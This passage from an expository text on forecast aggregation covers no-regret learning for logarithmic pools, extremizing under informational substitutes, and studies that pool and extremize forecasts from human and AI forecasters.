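where M is the greatest possible length of the gradient. Total regret can grow, but regret per question shrinks towards zero. For three experts and the quadratic score, the bound is about 0.10 per question after 10,000 questions and 0.01 after a million. That is slow, but it holds even if an adversary picks every forecast and outcome.

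### Why the log score needs calibrated experts

The log score is unbounded, so this theorem doesn't cover the logarithmic pool, and no learner can guarantee low regret against an unrestricted adversary. Suppose a learner will face 100 questions and starts by giving Expert 1 at least half the weight. Expert 1 gives the first event a probability of e⁻¹⁰⁰, Expert 2 gives it 50%, and the event happens. The pooled probability is about e⁻⁵⁰ at best, so the learner loses at least 50 points, while Expert 2 loses 0.69. If Expert 2 is perfect from then on, the learner can't make up the difference. With T questions, Expert 1 can give the first event a probability of e⁻ᵀ, and the learner loses about T/2 points, so her regret per question doesn't shrink as T grows.

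In a logarithmic pool, one expert who gives an outcome a very low probability can sharply lower the pool's probability for it. In the extreme case, which *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) calls the "veto effect", the pool gives an outcome zero probability if any expert with positive weight does. The linear pool doesn't have this problem, and earlier research on investment portfolios had already shown how to learn its weights under the log score.

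*No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2022), the basis of Chapter 6, restores a guarantee by assuming that every expert is *calibrated*, meaning that whenever an expert says 10%, the event has a 10% chance given that forecast. The adversary still decides how the experts' forecasts are related, but chance determines the outcome. This makes disasters like the one above rare. On a yes/no question, a calibrated expert has at most a 2q chance of giving the actual outcome a probability of q or less.

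The algorithm is a form of online mirror descent. It compares each expert's loss with the loss expected if the pooled forecast were correct, and shifts weight towards experts who did well by this measure. For each weight w, it adjusts w^(α−1), where α is a fixed number between 0 and 1/2, then converts the results back into weights that add up to 1. Since w^(α−1) becomes infinite as w approaches zero, no expert's weight ever reaches zero.

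The hardest part of the proof concerns well-informed experts with tiny weights, because ignoring them can cause large losses. But each such loss raises the neglected expert's weight, which limits further losses of the same kind. By tracking this effect, Neyman and Roughgarden show that the expected regret is at most of order √T log T. They also show that mirror descent with a constant step size can't do better than order √T. With small steps, the algorithm takes too long to identify the well-informed experts, and with large steps, it overshoots. Another kind of algorithm might do better.

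The bound still holds when experts are imperfectly calibrated, as long as no expert understates a probability by more than some constant factor. For example, it holds if events to which an expert assigns probability p happen at most 5p of the time.

### Trying the theory on AI forecasters

Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, tested pooling on forecasts from ForecastBench, a benchmark that collects predictions about real events before the outcomes are known. They sorted 70 AI forecasters into 16 overlapping groups and formed 1,121 pairs in which both models were weaker than the best in their group. They fitted each pair's weights on half the questions and tested them on the other half, using the quadratic score.

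| Pooling method | Pairs that matched or beat the best model |
|---|---|
| Linear, fitted weights | 28.1% |
| Log-odds, fitted weights | 7.5% |
| Linear, equal weights | 6.2% |
| Log-odds, equal weights | 4.6% |

This fits the advice to use the linear pool with the quadratic score, and it shows how much good weights can help. But the fitted weights didn't have to add up to 1, so these methods could also rescale the forecasts and aren't strictly QA pools. Among the equal-weight methods, which are QA pools, the difference was small, and the logarithmic pool even came within 5% of the best model's score slightly more often (33% of pairs against 31%). Neither result confirms or refutes the max-min theorem, which isn't about which pool is more accurate on average.

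The study also provides evidence on whether AI models are calibrated. Neyman and Roughgarden had defended their assumption by citing evidence that neural networks are calibrated on tasks such as image classification and language modelling, which are rather different from predicting world events. In 69% of the pairs, the fitted linear pool's calibration error was no greater than that of the group's best model, which suggests that even the best models could have been better calibrated.

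However, Peng and colleagues measured calibration by sorting forecasts into ten equal ranges and comparing the average forecast in each range with how often the events happened. The theorem depends on ratios at very small probabilities, which barely affect this measure. If a model assigns a probability of 0.01% to events that happen 1% of the time, this adds at most one percentage point to its calibration error, even though the forecast is too low by a factor of 100.

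A common kind of overconfidence could produce errors like this. Suppose a model reports log-odds twice as large as its evidence justifies. It will report 0.01% when it should report 1%, and 0.0001% when it should report 0.1%. The error grows without limit as the probabilities shrink, so no constant factor bounds it and the guarantee no longer applies. But the logarithmic pool may still work well. Tammet and colleagues show that for two such models with independent evidence and a prior of 50%, it gives exactly the right answer, because averaging the two doubled log-odds is the same as adding the correct ones.

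A principal who doubts her experts' calibration could instead restrict their forecasts to between, say, 1% and 99%. This bounds the log score, so ordinary gradient descent achieves regret of order √T without any assumption about calibration. But she could no longer tell a 1% chance of a hurricane from a 0.1% chance, and she chose the log score because that difference matters to her.

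## Extremizing when experts' information overlaps by an unknown amount

If all the experts give the same forecast, so does a QA pool, and learning better weights can't fix this limitation. Suppose two experts are forecasting tomorrow's flip of the coin from Chapter 3, whose bias is unknown. Each has watched one practice flip land heads, so each says 2/3. If they watched the same flip, 2/3 is also the right pooled forecast. If they watched different flips, the coin has landed heads twice and the right forecast is 3/4. The principal hears 2/3 from both experts in either case.

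*Extremizing* allows for the possibility that the experts know different things. The principal averages the forecasts, then pushes the average further from the prior, which is 1/2 for the coin:

pooled forecast = prior + d × (average forecast − prior)

The extremizing factor d is 1 for a plain average and more than 1 if the principal extremizes. She can apply the formula to probabilities or to log-odds. For two different flips, the right factor is 1.5 for probabilities and about 1.58 for log-odds. Both versions are special cases of *generalized pools*, which weight each expert's move away from the prior and let the weights add up to more than 1.

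With m experts, setting d = m adds up their updates. In log-odds, this is exactly right if the experts' evidence is independent given the outcome, meaning that someone who already knew the outcome would learn nothing about one expert's evidence from another's. This is why the right answer was 94% for the two models that both forecast 80%. The coin flips don't meet this condition, because they are independent given the coin's bias, and tomorrow's result doesn't reveal the bias. Adding the log-odds would give 80%, which is too high.

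Most experts share some of their evidence, so the best factor usually lies between 1 and m. A principal who doesn't know how much evidence the experts share still has to choose a factor.

### Guarding against the worst case

In *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, the basis of Chapter 7, Neyman and Roughgarden (2022) look for the method with the best guarantee across a broad class of information structures. They evaluate each method by its *approximation ratio*, which is the reduction in expected squared error it achieves compared with reporting the prior, divided by the reduction that someone with all the experts' evidence could achieve. The ratio is 1 for a method that does as well as possible and 0 for one that does no better than the prior.

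Without some restriction on the information structure, no method can guarantee more than 0. Suppose two experts each see a random bit, and the question is whether the bits differ (their XOR). Each expert says 50% whatever she sees, so the principal learns nothing, although the two bits together settle the question. *Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation* (2026) has a similar result: with unrestricted signals, no method has a better worst case than always saying 50%, which has an expected squared error of 0.25. But if the experts are calibrated, the average of their forecasts has an expected squared error of at most 0.25, and usually less.

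The two bits are *informational complements*, since each is worthless without the other. Neyman and Roughgarden therefore assume that the experts' signals are instead *informational substitutes*, with diminishing returns. The simplest version, *weak substitutes*, comes from earlier work by Yiling Chen and Bo Waggoner. Under this condition, learning one more signal reduces expected squared error by less if the principal already knows more of the others.

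Under weak substitutes, picking one of the m experts at random guarantees a ratio of 1/m. A signal learned after others is worth no more than it would be alone, so the experts' individual values add up to at least the value of all the evidence together. A randomly chosen expert therefore provides, on average, at least 1/m of that value.

Unfortunately, no method can guarantee more than this. The counterexample uses secret sharing, a technique from cryptography that splits a secret so that any r people can recover it together but any r − 1 learn nothing. Here the secret is +1 or −1, and the experts have to estimate it. A dealer picks r at random from 1 to m, announces it and gives each expert a share. (Each share is the value of a random polynomial of degree r − 1 at a different point, and the secret is the polynomial's constant term.)

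A group of k experts can recover the secret with probability k/m. Each additional expert therefore adds the same amount on average, which satisfies weak substitutes. But unless r = 1, no expert knows anything on her own, so they all report 0. Weak substitutes constrains only averages, so it holds even though the shares are complements for every r except 1.

### A stronger kind of substitutes

Neyman and Roughgarden rule out this example with a condition they call *projective substitutes*. Take any two groups of experts, A and B, and suppose that B tries to predict A's estimate. If both groups now learn some expert's signal, B's prediction must not get worse on average:

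E[(Y_A − Y_{A→B})²] ≥ E[(Y_{A+i} − Y_{A+i→B+i})²]

Y_A is the estimate that the experts in group A would make if they shared all their evidence. Y_{A→B} is group B's best prediction of that estimate, and "+i" means that the group also knows expert i's signal. Weak substitutes requires this condition only when B is part of A.

In the secret-sharing example with two experts, Expert 2 can always predict Expert 1's estimate, because it is 0 if r = 2 and the secret if r = 1, when both experts know the secret. But if Expert 2 shows Expert 1 her share when r = 2, he learns the secret and she can no longer predict his estimate, which violates projective substitutes.

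Many ordinary situations satisfy the condition. It always holds if the quantity is a sum of independent pieces and each expert knows some of them. For example, one weather website might use temperature and cloud cover while another uses temperature and humidity. If each measurement adds an independent amount to the expected rainfall, the websites' signals are projective substitutes, even though their information overlaps.

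### What averaging and extremizing guarantee

Under projective substitutes, averaging guarantees nearly twice as much as picking a random expert. The proof starts from an identity:

squared error of the average = average squared error − (sum of squared gaps between pairs of experts)/m²

Averaging helps more when the experts disagree more. The projective substitutes condition ensures that when they disagree little, their forecasts already improve a good deal on the prior, so averaging does reasonably well in either case.

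If the principal also knows the prior, she can do better by extremizing the average. The table gives the factors Neyman and Roughgarden recommend, the ratios those factors guarantee, and upper limits on the ratios any method could guarantee.

| Experts | Factor d | Random expert | Average | Limit without the prior | Average, then extremize | Limit with the prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.29 | 0.500 | 0.706 | 0.706 | 0.760 | 0.760 |
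| 3 | 1.42 | 0.333 | 0.520 | 0.556 | 0.596 | 0.750 |
| 5 | 1.53 | 0.200 | 0.336 | 0.360 | 0.412 | 0.556 |
| 7 | 1.58 | 0.143 | 0.248 | 0.265 | 0.314 | 0.438 |
| Many (m) | 1.73 | 1/m | 1.866/m | 2/m | 2.598/m | 4/m |

The ratios fall as the group grows because the standard of comparison is someone with all the experts' evidence, who may know far more when there are seven experts than when there are two. Extremizing the average has a stronger guarantee than any method that ignores the prior could have, so the base rate is worth looking up.

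The limit of about 4/m holds even for a principal who knows the whole information structure. Suppose each expert knows a private number and a number shared by all the experts, and the quantity is the sum of the shared number and all the private ones. The numbers are independent draws from the same normal distribution with mean zero. Each expert reports the sum of her two numbers, and the principal can't separate them. If she averages the reports, she gives too little weight to the private numbers, and if she adds them up, she counts the shared number m times. She does best by extremizing the average by a factor of 2m/(m + 1), which gives a ratio of 4m/(m + 1)².

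The recommended factor is a compromise for a similar reason. Suppose two experts either have exactly the same evidence or have independent evidence that adds up, and the principal doesn't know which. Averaging their updates achieves a ratio of 1 if the evidence is the same but only 0.75 if it is independent. Adding the updates achieves 0 if the evidence is the same and 1 if it is independent. Multiplying the average update by 4/3 achieves 0.89 in both cases. The projective substitutes condition also allows less convenient information structures, which bring the recommended factor down to 1.29. As the number of experts grows, the recommended factor approaches the square root of 3, or about 1.73.

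### Applying the factor to a forecast

Suppose it rains on 30% of days, and two websites put the chance of rain tomorrow at 60% and 70%. The average is 65%, which is 35 percentage points above the base rate. Multiplying those 35 points by 1.29 and adding the result to the base rate gives a pooled forecast of about 75%. If the websites' evidence were independent given the outcome, the right answer would be 89%.

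The direction of extremizing depends on the base rate. If it rained on 80% of days, the same two forecasts would be evidence against rain, and extremizing would lower their average from 65% to about 61%. A principal who wrongly assumed a base rate of 50% would get 69% instead of 75%.

The guarantee concerns average performance over many questions, so 75% isn't necessarily the correct probability for this one. It assumes that the experts report honest Bayesian estimates based on a common prior, that their signals are projective substitutes, and that the principal cares about squared error.

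The theorem is about quantities such as economic growth, and when the formula is applied to probabilities, it can give impossible values. If both websites said 90%, it would give about 107%. The principal could cap the forecast at 100% without increasing its squared error, but under the log score a forecast of 100% risks an infinite loss. Forecasters usually extremize log-odds, which avoids this because the result always stays between 0 and 1, but the theorem doesn't cover that method. Neyman left open whether a generalized logarithmic pool has a similar guarantee when Kullback-Leibler divergence replaces squared error.

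### Evidence from human forecasters

Ville Satopää and colleagues (2014) compared pooling methods on about 1,300 people's forecasts for 69 geopolitical questions. The extremized logarithmic pool had the best quadratic score. Even without extremizing, the logarithmic pool beat the average probability and the median. An extremizing factor of about 2 worked well, which is more than the theorem recommends for any group size.

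Sevilla (2021), in *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts*, applied Neyman's factor to the log-odds of forecasts on Metaculus, a website where people forecast public events. He noted that the theorem didn't clearly apply, but he found that the method performed well and tentatively recommended it. His default version pushes forecasts away from 50%. He was more hesitant about pushing them away from the historical rate at which questions resolve "yes". That version is closer to the theorem but requires the rate to be reasonably stable.

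The Metaculus evidence is weaker than it looks, partly because the result depends on the extremizing factor. In an earlier comparison, Sevilla's extremized pool didn't beat the alternatives until he lowered the factor to 1.5 at Neyman's suggestion. When one critic chose the factor using the latest 100 resolved questions and applied it to the next ones, the extremized pool performed almost the same as the median and the ordinary logarithmic pool over about 200 questions.

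The critic also pointed out that Metaculus forecasts had been underconfident. Extremizing corrects underconfidence even if all the forecasters have the same information, so a better score from extremizing doesn't show that Neyman's explanation is right. Metaculus users can also see the community's forecast before they make their own, which gives them more information in common and weakens the case for extremizing.

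### Extremizing AI forecasts

Underconfidence is probably also the main reason why extremizing helps some AI forecasters. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, describe a system from the investment firm Bridgewater that runs OpenAI's o3 model ten times on each question. Each run searches the news independently. They tested several ways of pooling the ten forecasts on ForecastBench. The scores below are the squared error of the probability of "yes", so lower is better:

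| Method | Squared error |
|---|---|
| One run | 0.1182 |
| Average of ten runs | 0.1140 |
| Average log-odds, multiplied by √3 | 0.1085 |
| Log-odds of the average, multiplied by √3 | 0.1076 |

Multiplying the log-odds by √3 helped more than averaging ten runs did. Alur and colleagues took that factor from Neyman and Roughgarden but didn't apply it as the theorem does. They extremized log-odds instead of probabilities, and they moved away from 50% instead of from each question's base rate. They also used √3, the limit for very large groups, while the recommended factor for ten experts is about 1.63.

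Their own explanation is that language models hedge. When they asked o3 whether a swimmer would still hold a world record a month later, it lowered its forecast from 98% to 97% to allow for unknown risks. Such hedging is a reason to extremize even a single forecast. Neyman's reason applies only to pooled forecasts, and it should matter less for ten runs of one model than for ten people with different sources.

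The effect of extremizing depends on the starting point, as another of their examples of hedging shows. The model had to forecast whether an index of corporate bonds would rise over a month. Its forecast was 60%, based on the index having risen about 61% of the time and little other evidence. If all ten runs had given 60%, multiplying their log-odds by √3 would have moved the forecast away from 50%, to 67%. Extremizing from the base rate would have moved it to 59%. The index did rise, but one outcome can't show that 60% was too cautious.

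The best factor also varied between forecasters, from 2.27 for the AI system to 1.72 for the median of a group of superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. When Alur and colleagues fitted the correction on a different set of questions, the error was 0.1104, higher than with the fixed √3 but lower than with no correction. Newer models may hedge more or less than o3, so a principal should check the factor against recent results for the model she uses.

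How much pooling helps depends on how much the forecasts differ. In their review of earlier research, Peng and colleagues note that frontier models' forecasts can be highly correlated, so the most accurate models don't necessarily make the best group. A less accurate forecaster can still improve the combined forecast. On a set of prediction-market questions, the Bridgewater system had a higher error than the market price (0.126 against 0.111), but combining the two gave a lower error than the price alone.

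*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) reports on a tournament in which 20 language models and a group of people predicted how business ventures would fare. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, did better alone than when its predictions were combined with those of the best human, the next two models, all the other models, or all the other models and people. This suggests that adding mediocre forecasters can make an excellent forecaster's predictions worse. It doesn't contradict Neyman and Roughgarden, who compare the average with a random expert, not with whichever expert turns out to be best. It isn't evidence against extremizing either, because the tournament combined rankings and relative scores instead of probabilities.

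### When agreement implies accuracy

Experts who can talk to each other may not need a principal to pool their forecasts. Robert Aumann showed in 1976 that two honest Bayesians with a common prior can reach agreement by taking turns stating their current estimates. Scott Aaronson showed in 2005 that the number of messages they need to reach approximate agreement doesn't depend on how much they know.

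However, they may agree on a poor estimate. The two experts with random bits both say 50% from the start, so they agree before either has learned anything from the other. In Chapter 8, Neyman, Rafael Frongillo and Bo Waggoner prove that this can't happen under a condition called *rectangle substitutes*, which requires diminishing returns to hold both at the start and after any narrowing of the signals each expert might have received. For a quantity between 0 and 1, if a quarter of the mean squared gap between the experts' estimates is at most ε, each estimate has a mean squared distance of at most 10ε^(1/3) from what they would believe if they shared everything. This bound is weak in practice, because guaranteeing a mean squared distance of at most 0.01 requires ε to be at most a billionth.

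The theorem suggests when to trust market prices. Traders reveal part of what they believe by buying and selling, much as the two experts do by stating estimates. If the traders' information satisfies the condition and they agree on a price, that price should reflect nearly everything they know. But the theorem assumes honest communication, and a trader may profit by withholding information until later.
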